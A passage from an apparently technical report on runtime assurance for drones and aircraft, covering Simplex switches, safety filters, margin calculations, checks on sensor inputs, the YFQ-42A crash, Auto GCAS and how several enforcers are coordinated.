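In the other study, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for drones, and Mehmood and colleagues had extended it from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. With three aircraft, the controller on its own let two of them pass 175 feet apart. When the enforcer checked the controller's plans against a 1,500-foot limit, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the enforcer allowed 1,600 feet and so disturbed the planned routes much less. With 15 aircraft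 and 240 state variables, the networks alone caused a collision. The enforcer kept all the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they began to move roughly like traffic on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this pattern.

This is strong evidence that an enforcer can produce safe behaviour from two unreliable controllers when it has an exact model. The result depends heavily on that model, because the margin was only half a foot, which an F-16 at the simulated speed covers in less than a thousandth of a second. The study also treats the whole group as one system, so a real version would need every aircraft to share its state and follow the common plan.

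Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor handled 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code or more processors would help. A check that runs out of time does not endanger the aircraft, because they continue with the stored plan, but if this happened often, the primary controller would rarely fly them.

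### Giving control back

In the original Simplex designs, a primary controller that had proposed a dangerous command stayed off until a person turned it on again. That is safe, but a drone on a ten-hour patrol could lose most of its mission to one bad command. If control returns as soon as the state looks safe, the primary controller may head straight for the limit again, causing the two controllers to alternate rapidly. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride.

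The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, did this for a simulated rover that a neural network steered among obstacles. The rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The enforcer adds 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for the gaps between the rover's sensors, so it takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so the network has several steps before it can trigger another takeover.

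Their other method simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control to it if the network would not trigger a takeover in that time. This suits systems where distance from the limit is a poor measure of safety. They used it for a simulated artificial pancreas, in which an overdose of insulin keeps acting after the pump has stopped.

Neural Simplex also tries to correct the fault that caused the takeover. While the backup controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands that nobody carries out. The computer simulates what each one would have done, gives it a large penalty if it would have required a takeover, and retrains the network on the results. Over 10,000 simulated rover trips, the enforcer took over in 456, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the enforcer on 1,000 new starting positions:

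| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have needed a takeover | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover met. For the pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately used a badly trained network. It needed a takeover in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 updates.

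Both results come from simulation, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout. Eight failures in 1,000 are still far too many for a vehicle without an enforcer. Retraining reduces how often the backup acts, but the safety guarantee still comes from the enforcer.

### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

The two laboratory systems that Nesti and colleagues built both differ usefully from the textbook design. In the pendulum system, a pole on a rotating arm, an explicit monitor combines the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into a single index. The index is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller is certain to recover. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control to the neural network at 0.1. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, and the backup rebalanced it.

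Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond, but the complete trip from sensor reading to neural network and back took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A slightly larger network might therefore miss its deadlines. The monitor would detect this because it also checks that the network's output is fresh.

This monitor left out the one-step prediction, so in principle a single bad command could take the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they accepted because time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the region while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the backup would fail. The pendulum is therefore good experimental evidence, but the proof for Simplex does not fully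 apply to it.

The rover drives itself along a corridor. As it approaches a wall, the safe controller caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops it until a person approves a restart. In the outer zones the controller acts as a crude filter, since it reduces the network's command without replacing it, while in the innermost zone it acts as a switch and replaces the command with a stop.

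The rover did not hit the wall when its controller ordered a constant speed close to the maximum of 3 metres per second. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the caps slowed the rover near the walls and it finished the course without stopping. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so the distances suit that rover in that corridor, and a wetter floor would require new tests.

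### A blended filter on a fighter jet

Filters have also flown on a full-size aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Their filter, Guardrails, supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break its limits. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. (Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software.)

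Guardrails avoids both the optimization and the gradient. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest safety margin along the path. It then mixes two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is 1 when the margin h is zero and shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. In the braking vehicle example, with λ = e^(−0.05h) and a primary controller that commands cruising, the vehicle would brake at 0.5 m/s² at 90 metres, 0.9 m/s² at 80 metres and 4 m/s² at 50 metres.

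The theorem for this rule guarantees that the aircraft stays among the states from which the backup works. The guarantee holds if the aircraft starts in one of those states and behaves as the model predicts, the backup manoeuvre keeps it in the backup set once it arrives, and the functions involved are continuous. In these flights the geofence was a single straight line, so an aircraft that had turned round could fly away from it indefinitely. In a closed area, the backup would have to end in something like a circle.

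Guardrails completed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both limits. In another test, it turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence and kept it parallel while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the geofence. The later tests combined the geofence with an altitude floor and a limit on load factor.

The results also show that the real aircraft did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. The load factor was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails never commanded a value outside that range, but the measured value overshot it by fractions of a g. In the model, the aircraft's response approaches the commanded value without passing it, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues note that a small margin would have solved the problem.

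Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails also began to act quite far from the floor. Giving the backup more weight near the limit would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

Another drawback of blending is that it can alter safe commands, because the weight depends on the aircraft's state and not on whether the pilot's command is dangerous. Near the geofence, a pilot could already be turning safely to the left, and blending would weaken that turn if the backup commanded a right turn. A filter that solves the optimization problem leaves a command unchanged if it satisfies the constraint.

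The flights are good evidence that a filter can enforce several limits on a fast aircraft against a determined human pilot. They are weaker evidence about learned software, which the filter did not supervise in these tests. The mathematics is the same for any primary controller, but a neural network might issue commands that change much faster than a pilot's, and the simplified model leaves out the aircraft's response to such commands.

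### Criteria for choosing

Smoothness matters most for a vehicle that spends a long time near a limit, such as a drone patrolling a border. A switch would keep forcing the drone off course, whereas a filter can let it fly parallel to the boundary. For a limit that the vehicle should almost never approach, an abrupt response may be better. The F-16's ground-avoidance system waits until after an alert pilot would have acted, so that it does not interfere with low flying.

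An explicit switch suits systems with little computing power because it needs the least, as the pendulum example shows. However, it is available only when the system is simple enough for someone to work out the safe set beforehand. For more complicated vehicles, a switch that simulates its backup manoeuvre needs less computing than a filter that also needs gradients. Blending needs about as much computing as the switch.

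All of these designs need an accurate model, but model errors affect them differently. Suppose that every braking command in the example produces only 90 per cent of the expected effect. The switched vehicle starts braking 50 metres from the boundary, needs 55.6 metres to stop, and crosses by 5.6 metres. The filtered vehicle crosses by only about 10 centimetres, because it started braking earlier and corrected its braking as the shortfall appeared. The difference is mostly due to the earlier start, and a switch with a 6-metre buffer would also have stopped the vehicle in time. A filter is more exposed to errors about what each command does, because it uses the model to calculate the command, while a backup controller that applies full braking does not.

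Switches are easier to certify than filters. A reviewer can examine the monitor, the switching logic and the backup controller separately, and a fixed manoeuvre such as "level the wings and pull up" is easy to test in advance. The first ASTM standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft was based on Simplex, and Hobbs and colleagues report that a second version made it possible to use filters. For a filter, the reviewer must also be convinced that the optimization always has a solution and that the computer always finds it in time.

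For most unmanned vehicles, a switch with a simulated backup manoeuvre is therefore a sensible starting point. A filter is worth the extra work where the mission keeps the vehicle close to a limit, but a vehicle with a filter still needs a switch. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for when the optimization has no solution, and something has to detect this and hand over control.

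## Setting safety margins and checking the enforcer's inputs

An ideal switch, with no delay and perfect sensors, can let a vehicle approach a boundary at 20 metres per second and start braking 50 metres away. A real enforcer acts late, its measurements are slightly wrong, and the vehicle's brakes may be weaker than modelled. The safety margin is the extra distance that covers these differences. It covers only errors that someone has quantified, so the designer also needs a way to detect larger ones.

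### From 50 metres to 91

Suppose the brakes take hold half a second after the vehicle reaches the trigger point. The primary controller is still in charge during that time. Because it is untrusted, the designer has to assume that it accelerates the vehicle towards the boundary at the maximum rate, 4 m/s². The vehicle would then cover 10.5 m and reach 22 m/s before the brakes take hold.

From that speed, full braking would stop the vehicle in 60.5 metres. If worn brakes or a heavy load reduce deceleration to 3.2 m/s², it needs 75.6 metres. The navigation system may also place the vehicle 5 metres farther from the boundary than it is.

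| Condition added | Trigger distance |
|---|---|
| None | 50 m |
| Half a second of delay, at constant speed | 60 m |
| Acceleration during the delay | 71 m |
| Braking weakened to 3.2 m/s² | 86 m |
| Position error of 5 m | 91 m |

In general, the trigger distance is

D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + e

where v is the speed, τ the total delay, a the greatest acceleration the primary controller can command, b the weakest braking and e the position error. A filter needs the same allowances in its barrier function.

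Together, the conditions add more distance than the sum of their separate effects. Weak brakes alone would add 12.5 metres to the ideal trigger distance, but they add 15 here because the vehicle is moving faster when braking starts. The formula also assumes that the enforcer's speed measurement is exact. If the measured speed is 1 metre per second too low, the vehicle needs another 7.5 metres, which is more than the allowance for position.

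Self-driving cars can use nearly the same formula to keep their distance from the car in front. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* describes a rule that makes the car brake as soon as the gap falls below a calculated minimum. This minimum is smaller than for a fixed boundary because the car in front also needs distance to stop. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s², it travels another 25 metres before stopping, so the required gap is 61 metres, excluding any allowance for position error.

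The result depends on parameters that someone must choose. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its software for this rule, offers values only as suggestions. It gives about 2 seconds as a common-sense response time for human drivers and notes that an automated vehicle's could be much shorter. With a 2-second delay, the trigger distance in the boundary example would increase from 91 metres to about 176 metres.

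Drone operators make a similar calculation. Around the area where they plan to fly, they add a contingency volume, which the drone may enter while it recovers from a problem. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds up errors in position and mapping, the distance flown during the reaction time, and the distance needed for the manoeuvre. For a drone that stops by tilting backwards at an angle φ, the manoeuvre distance is v²/(2g tan φ). At 20 metres per second, with a 30-degree tilt, a one-second reaction and 7 metres of combined errors, the volume has to be about 62 metres wide. This method assumes constant speed during the reaction, so it doesn't allow for software that is accelerating the drone towards the limit. *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, requires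 applicants to explain how they determined the size of the volume.

### What the margin costs

In a square test area 500 metres on each side, an ideal enforcer would let the vehicle travel at 20 metres per second in any direction over 64 per cent of the ground. With the 91-metre trigger, this falls to 40 per cent. In a corridor 200 metres wide, the strip where the vehicle can travel at that speed in any direction narrows from 100 metres to 18.

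The vehicle can still use the rest of the ground if it slows down. At 5 metres per second the trigger is about 16 metres from the boundary, and even a stationary vehicle has to stay 6 metres away in case its primary controller makes it accelerate suddenly. Applying the 91-metre limit at every speed would therefore waste a lot of space.

The margin also causes unnecessary interventions. Suppose the primary controller always starts braking 70 metres from the boundary. The vehicle would stop in time even with the weakened brakes, so an ideal switch would never intervene. But the enforcer with the 91-metre trigger takes over on every approach, because nothing guarantees that the primary controller will brake. If none of the conditions that the margin allows for occurs and the brakes respond at once, the vehicle stops 41 metres short of the boundary.

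The developers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system measured how early an intervention could come before it annoyed pilots. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots in a 1995 study flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles, started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable, and then rated its timing. The developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The 91-metre trigger acts about 2 seconds before that moment, so it would fail this test. (A limit for pilots in a dive need not suit a ground vehicle, but the measure works for both.)

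False alarms can also reduce safety. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The F-16 therefore offers a normal mode and a second mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm but an undetected person may get hurt. Even when a learned primary controller replaces the pilot, an operator whose missions keep failing might switch the enforcer off.

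### Budgeting the delay

The half second in the example has to come from somewhere. An engineer can divide it among the stages between an event and the vehicle's response:

| Stage | Assumptions | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A reading every 100 ms, plus 50 ms of processing | 100 ms | 150 ms |
| Monitor | A check every 100 ms, plus 30 ms of computing | 80 ms | 130 ms |
| Data bus | Two crossings of 10 ms each | 20 ms | 20 ms |
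| Actuator | 200 ms until the brakes reach full force | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | | 400 ms | 500 ms |

The waiting between readings and between monitor cycles accounts for 200 of the 500 milliseconds and is easy to forget. An engineer who added only the processing, transmission and actuator times would get 300 milliseconds and set the trigger about 10 metres too close to the boundary.

When the delay is near half a second, each additional tenth of a second adds about 5 metres to the required margin, as much as the entire position error. Running the monitor twice as often would therefore reduce the margin by 2.5 metres. If the design has to tolerate one lost sensor reading, the delay allowance must include another 100 milliseconds.

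The budget may also be too cautious. It assumes that the vehicle keeps accelerating until the brakes reach full force, but the enforcer cuts the throttle when it orders braking. If the throttle responds immediately, acceleration ends after 300 milliseconds and the trigger moves in to about 86 metres. The designer would need to measure the throttle's response to justify this change. Each sensor reading should also include the time it was taken, so that the monitor can use the commands issued since then to estimate where the vehicle is now.

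### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

The 91-metre trigger is calculated from worst-case bounds. The designer can therefore claim that the vehicle will never cross the boundary as long as the delay is at most half a second, the braking is at least 3.2 m/s² and the position error is at most 5 metres. The designer doesn't need to know how often each worst case occurs or whether they tend to occur together.

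For a complicated vehicle, the worst combination may not be obvious. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter whose model includes a disturbance that can take any value within a stated range, and whose safety condition must hold for every value. That would normally require infinitely many checks, but if the range is a shape with flat sides and corners, checking the corners is enough because the condition varies linearly between them. An enforcer that simulates a backup manoeuvre can instead calculate a box containing every state the disturbances might lead to, and require the whole box to stay within the limits. The box is usually larger than necessary, which adds to the margin.

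*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines Mobileye's rule and finds that worst-case bounds may severely restrict what the car can do when the vehicle, the road and the environment vary a lot, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. (Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time.) On ice, for example, braking might fall to 1 m/s², which would move the trigger in the boundary example to about 258 metres. On an icy slope of one in ten, gravity could cancel the braking. No margin would then be enough, so the designer has to keep the vehicle off such slopes.

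A probabilistic bound supports a different claim, such as "on any approach, the chance of crossing is below one in a million". If the position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres, it exceeds 5 metres in the dangerous direction about 0.6 per cent of the time. An allowance of 9.5 metres reduces the chance of an error exceeding the allowance to about one in a million, and 12 metres reduces it to about one in a billion.

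This benefit depends on the normal distribution still holding that far from the average. Near tall buildings, reflected satellite signals can cause errors of tens of metres far more often than the distribution predicts. Heavy rain can weaken the brakes and blind a camera at the same time, yet probabilistic margins often assume that errors are independent and that several large ones rarely coincide. Even an accurate probability must be multiplied by the number of times a vehicle approaches a boundary. If 50 vehicles each approach one 100 times a day, a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it on each approach means roughly one crossing every 200 days.

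A designer will probably need both kinds, because a fixed processor schedule can enforce a hard limit on much of the delay, but wind and navigation errors have no such limit. The designer then claims that the vehicle stays inside while the stated bounds hold, and that the bounds hold with a stated probability. Most of the evidence has to support the second claim.

### The inputs behind the calculation

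An enforcer that calculates correctly can still fail if its inputs are wrong. It gets the vehicle's position from the navigation system, and a margin that allows for 5 metres of position error won't cover an error of 50. It gets the limits from terrain and map data. A map with one height for every 90 metres of ground can miss a narrow peak, and no map shows a crane put up yesterday. The F-16 system's requirements call for terrain data accurate enough to ensure safety and avoid nuisance alarms, since a map that overstates a hill's height causes needless recoveries.

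Mass determines how strongly the vehicle responds to a given force. If the brakes supply a fixed force, a vehicle that is 25 per cent heavier than modelled slows at 3.2 m/s² instead of 4, which is the weak-braking case in the example. In an aircraft, extra weight also raises the stalling speed, and the position of the centre of gravity affects how readily the nose moves up or down. Weight and centre of gravity both change in flight as the engine burns fuel and the aircraft releases weapons.

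Traffic information goes out of date quickly. If two aircraft are closing at 400 metres per second, a 2-second-old position report is wrong by 800 metres. Aircraft that do not broadcast their position are missing altogether, so an empty traffic display does not mean that the sky is empty.

### Checking the inputs

Hobbs and colleagues mention two simple software checks. The enforcer can watch for a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows a component is still running. It can also run reasonableness checks, which reject values outside a plausible range. A position that jumps 100 metres in a tenth of a second implies a speed of 1,000 metres per second, so the enforcer can discard it. But an error that grows by 1 metre per second passes both checks, and after 90 seconds it far exceeds the allowance.

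To catch a slow error, the enforcer needs a second source that fails for different reasons. It can compare satellite navigation with an inertial system, which measures the vehicle's accelerations without using radio signals. A radar altimeter can test the navigation and the terrain map together, because the measured height above the ground should match the aircraft's altitude minus the terrain height on the map. The aircraft can also check its mass on the runway. If the engine should produce 4 m/s² at the expected weight but the aircraft accelerates at only 3.2 m/s², there is reason to stop, because the aircraft is too heavy, the engine is weak or something is dragging.

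Comparing two sources affects the safety margin. Suppose two working position sensors are each accurate to 5 metres. Their readings can differ by 10 metres, so the enforcer should raise an alarm only above that. But a faulty sensor can then be wrong by 15 metres without triggering the alarm, if the good one is wrong by 5 in the same direction. An enforcer that relied on the faulty sensor would have to allow for 15 metres of error and trigger at 101. If it instead always uses whichever reading is closer to the boundary, an allowance of 5 metres is still enough as long as one sensor works, though there will be more false alarms.

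A disagreement between two sources also does not show which one is wrong. With a third source, a majority vote can reject a single faulty source, but not two that share a fault.

### When the inputs cannot be trusted

Designers must decide in advance what the enforcer should do when a check fails. The F-16 system does not intervene, because one of its requirements forbids an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if a faulty inertial navigation system gave the wrong attitude, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements and "prevent collisions" last.

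That order makes sense when an alert pilot is on board and can still fly the aircraft. If the primary controller is learned software, an enforcer that does not intervene leaves the vehicle unprotected from the software it was supposed to check. An unmanned vehicle therefore usually needs a fallback that requires fewer inputs.

A ground vehicle can often stop, since braking does not require knowing its position. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation may be able to continue on its inertial system for a while, but its safety margin must grow with the position error. If that error increases by half a metre per second, the trigger distance in the example grows from 91 to 151 metres in two minutes, so the aircraft should head away from the boundary at once. Circling is risky because an aircraft that holds a constant bank without knowing its position drifts with the wind, moving 600 metres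 every minute in a wind of 10 metres per second.

The best fallback depends on which input has failed. An aircraft with doubtful terrain data should climb, but climbing may be the wrong choice if the aircraft has also lost track of the traffic above it. Cutting the power requires almost no information and may be the best option over an empty range, but it may be the worst over a town.

### When the only perception is learned

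Some of the enforcer's inputs come from neural networks. A small delivery vehicle might have a camera as its only sensor and use a trained network to find people in the image. A simple, verified enforcer does not make that network's output reliable.

A margin helps protect people whom the detector places a few metres from their true position, but not people it misses. Repeated images give limited help because the cause of a miss, such as dark clothing at dusk, usually persists from one image to the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 1 per cent of people in each image would almost never miss the same person ten times in a row, but a persistent cause makes this more likely. The designer therefore has to measure misses per encounter rather than per image.

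The best remedy is to add another kind of sensor with an easier task. To avoid a collision, the enforcer can usually rely on detecting whether something solid is in the way, without identifying it as a person. Radar or a laser scanner can often do this without a trained network. A second neural network is a weaker remedy, because two networks trained on similar images may fail on the same ones.

If no other sensor is practical, the designer can restrict where, when and how fast the vehicle operates. Suppose tests in daylight show that the detector is dependable only within 60 metres. Solving the trigger formula for speed gives a limit of about 15 metres per second for avoiding a stationary person, and a lower one for someone walking towards the vehicle. The enforcer can apply that limit without using the image. It can also stop the vehicle when the image goes dark or freezes, though a clear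 image does not guarantee a correct detection.

The claim has to reflect this. A designer can show that the vehicle will stop in time for every person the detector reports beyond a given distance, but for everyone else the only evidence is the detector's miss rate, measured under stated conditions.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On April 6, 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A prototype crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reported no injuries and gave no cause. Its later *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that the aircraft was a total loss and attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". After investigating jointly with the Air Force, the company changed the software. Flights resumed on May 20, a spokesman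 told Defense One (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*).

The fault lay on the trusted side of the boundary. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission autonomy that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The public accounts do not establish whether any mission autonomy was running or whether the aircraft carried an enforcer, so the crash is not evidence about either. They also do not establish whether the autopilot received wrong data or miscalculated from correct data, or how the error brought the aircraft down.

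The company's president, David Alexander, gave more background in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown almost 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could make fighter-like turns without overloading the airframe, and it had flown only about 43 times. (Alexander spoke after flights resumed, so the number before the crash may have been lower.) The new autopilot also contains the limits that protect the aircraft. These have to change with speed because air forces on a control surface roughly quadruple when the speed doubles. Alexander said this scaling "gets really complicated".

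Even 43 flights without a failure would have ruled out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 7 per cent per flight. The 700,000 sorties do not make up for the small number of flights, because they tested different software on gentler aircraft. Trust in flight software has to rest on evidence about that particular software, and placing it on the trusted side of an interface does not provide that evidence. An enforcer that checks headings but relies on the flight autonomy to carry them out needs this evidence too, because a correct recovery command does not help if the autopilot cannot fly it.

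Colonel Helfrich defended the Air Force's approach of accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations. That approach is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft flying from a desert airport. The production order that followed in June reflects the Air Force's confidence in the aircraft, but only many more flights can show how reliable the new autopilot is.

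## Coordinating several enforcers and recovering after an intervention

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is the best-documented enforcer in service. Its task is easy in two respects, because it enforces only one constraint and returns control to a pilot when it finishes. A drone may carry separate enforcers for terrain, traffic and airspace, and their commands can conflict. After an intervention, control may also return to the same software that made the intervention necessary.

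### How Auto GCAS works

As Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, and The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* describe it, Auto GCAS repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, heading, bank angle and weight.
2. It predicts a path for the aircraft.
3. It compares that path with a profile of the ground, which it builds from stored elevation data.
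4. If the path stays clear of the profile, it does nothing. When the two touch, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, it stops pulling and the pilot has control again.

Hook and Skoog call the predicted path an "escape trajectory" in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The aircraft would follow this path if it began to recover now, so a pilot can dive steeply at a target as long as a pull-up would still work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one of the first pilots the system saved was in a steep strafing attack.

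In the May 2016 rescue, according to The War Zone, the student lost consciousness at about 8.3 g, just above 17,000 feet, and the aircraft went into a steepening dive in full afterburner. After 22 seconds it was pointing almost 50 degrees below the horizon and going supersonic. The instructor first called for a recovery as it passed 12,320 feet. Auto GCAS acted at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student woke and briefly pulled harder than the system does, and the aircraft levelled out at around 4,370 feet, with as little as 2,940 feet showing on the radar altimeter. The whole episode took just under 30 seconds. (Hobbs and colleagues have the aircraft falling from 17,000 to 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. That would take an average descent of 900 feet per second, and even at 652 knots and 50 degrees it was descending at only about 840.)

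At that speed and angle, a steady 5 g pull uses about 3,200 feet of height. The aircraft lost 4,390 feet, so rolling upright and building up the pull probably used most of the rest. The height lost in the pull grows with the square of the speed, so at 450 knots it would have been about 1,500 feet. But Auto GCAS cannot slow the aircraft because it has no control over the throttle. Cenciotti (2016), in *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, warned that the system might be unable to start a recovery that requires less power.

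The system also depends on GPS and a terrain database, as AFRL acknowledges, and on the aircraft's other computers. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that after a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor pointed out that Auto GCAS cannot act if the mission computer that feeds it data has failed. The aircraft that crashed did not have the system. Taiwan had been discussing it with the United States since 2018, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and Lockheed Martin had to develop a way to connect a digital enforcer to them. Adding an enforcer to an aircraft without a suitable interface can evidently take most of a decade.

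The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, which the laboratory helped develop, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives slightly higher figures of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. A company executive also said 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. These counts show that the system works in real emergencies, but they don't give its success rate because they leave out recoveries that came too late or never started. Other operators seem convinced. The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

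### Two correct enforcers and one crash

Mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, second only to hitting the ground. AFRL and Lockheed Martin therefore built a companion system to prevent air collisions, and then a combined one, Auto ICAS, which Thuloweit describes as making the air-collision part "ground-aware". This matters because an aircraft that dives to avoid another may hit the ground. AFRL tested Auto ICAS successfully in 2017 but still could not field it in 2021, because the aircraft had no data link fast and secure enough to exchange their positions.

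A simple case shows why two separate units would not be enough. A drone is flying at 100 metres per second and an altitude of 1,000 metres towards a long ridge, 1,050 metres high. Another aircraft, at 1,150 metres, will be over the ridge when the drone gets there. The drone can climb at 10 metres per second and bank at up to 30 degrees. It carries two enforcers that different teams built and verified. The ground unit keeps it at least 50 metres above the terrain, and the traffic unit keeps it at least 150 metres below the other aircraft.

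The drone is flying at 1,000 metres. The ground unit requires it to cross the ridge at 1,100 metres, but the traffic unit requires it to cross no higher than 1,000. The climb takes ten seconds, so the ground unit correctly waits until the ridge is 1,000 metres away before commanding it. The traffic unit correctly does nothing until then, when it blocks the climb. Turning away would have satisfied both units, but the turn has a radius of almost 1.8 kilometres, so the drone needed to begin it about eight seconds earlier.

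Neither unit malfunctioned, but each relied on an escape from its own hazard, and nobody had checked that a single escape would work for both. The safe set for two constraints together is usually smaller than the overlap between their separate safe sets, so verifying each enforcer separately does not show that they are safe together.

### Priority, optimization and consequence

Once the drone is too close to turn, no command satisfies both constraints. The designer's rule for combining the enforcers then determines which constraint the drone breaks and by how much.

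With fixed priority, the designer ranks the constraints before flight. On NASA's eight-rotor drone, for example, immediate landing ranked above hovering. The rule is easy to test because the same combination of alarms always produces the same response. However, one order has to suit every situation. Terrain should normally come before a geofence, since straying 20 metres outside the permitted area is better than hitting a hill. But if the geofence surrounds an artillery range in use, and the terrain alarm comes from a small intrusion into a cautious buffer, the same order could send the aircraft into the greater danger.

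Joint optimization puts all the constraints into one filter. If some command satisfies them all, the filter finds it. To get an answer when no such command exists, the designer can let the filter break constraints at a price:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² + w₁s₁² + w₂s₂²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the amounts by which the command u falls short of each constraint, and w₁ and w₂ are the penalties. If the penalties are large enough for the first term to be negligible, the drone's possible outcomes are:

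| Rule | Climb rate | Height above the ridge | Distance below the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground unit has priority | 10 m/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| Traffic unit has priority | 0 | Hits the ridge | – |
| Optimization, equal penalties | 5 m/s | Hits the top of the ridge | – |
| Optimization, ground penalty nine times larger | 9 m/s | 40 m | 60 m |

Equal penalties produce a disastrous compromise between two good commands. Unequal penalties work better, but they are a numerical ranking that somebody still has to choose. The optimization would have been much more useful eight seconds earlier, provided that its safe set accounted for both hazards. A filter that simply combines two barrier functions, each built around its own escape maneuver, can leave the vehicle with no safe option, just like the two separate units.

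Ranking by consequence compares the harm that breaking each constraint would cause in the present situation. A geofence around an empty field counts for less than one around a school. For the drone at the ridge, the ranking depends on who is aboard. If the drone is empty and the other aircraft has a crew, a collision between them would be far worse than a crash on the ridge. But passing 50 metres below an aircraft usually does no harm, while flying level into a ridge always destroys the drone. The ranking has to include probability as well as severity, and both are harder to verify than a fixed list.

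### EVAA

NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) ranks by consequence. It grew out of Auto GCAS. Between 2012 and 2017, engineers restructured that software to fit any type of vehicle, then added geofencing and a system for choosing where to land after an engine failure. The concept also led to an industry standard for runtime assurance.

Hook and Skoog describe a network of monitors, each responsible for one hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or an airspace boundary. When a monitor detects danger, it sends a requested manoeuvre and a rating of the consequence to a module called the Moral Compass, which selects the request with the highest consequence and sets a switch. A separate component translates the request into commands that an ordinary autopilot can follow, so the monitors do not need their own flight controllers.

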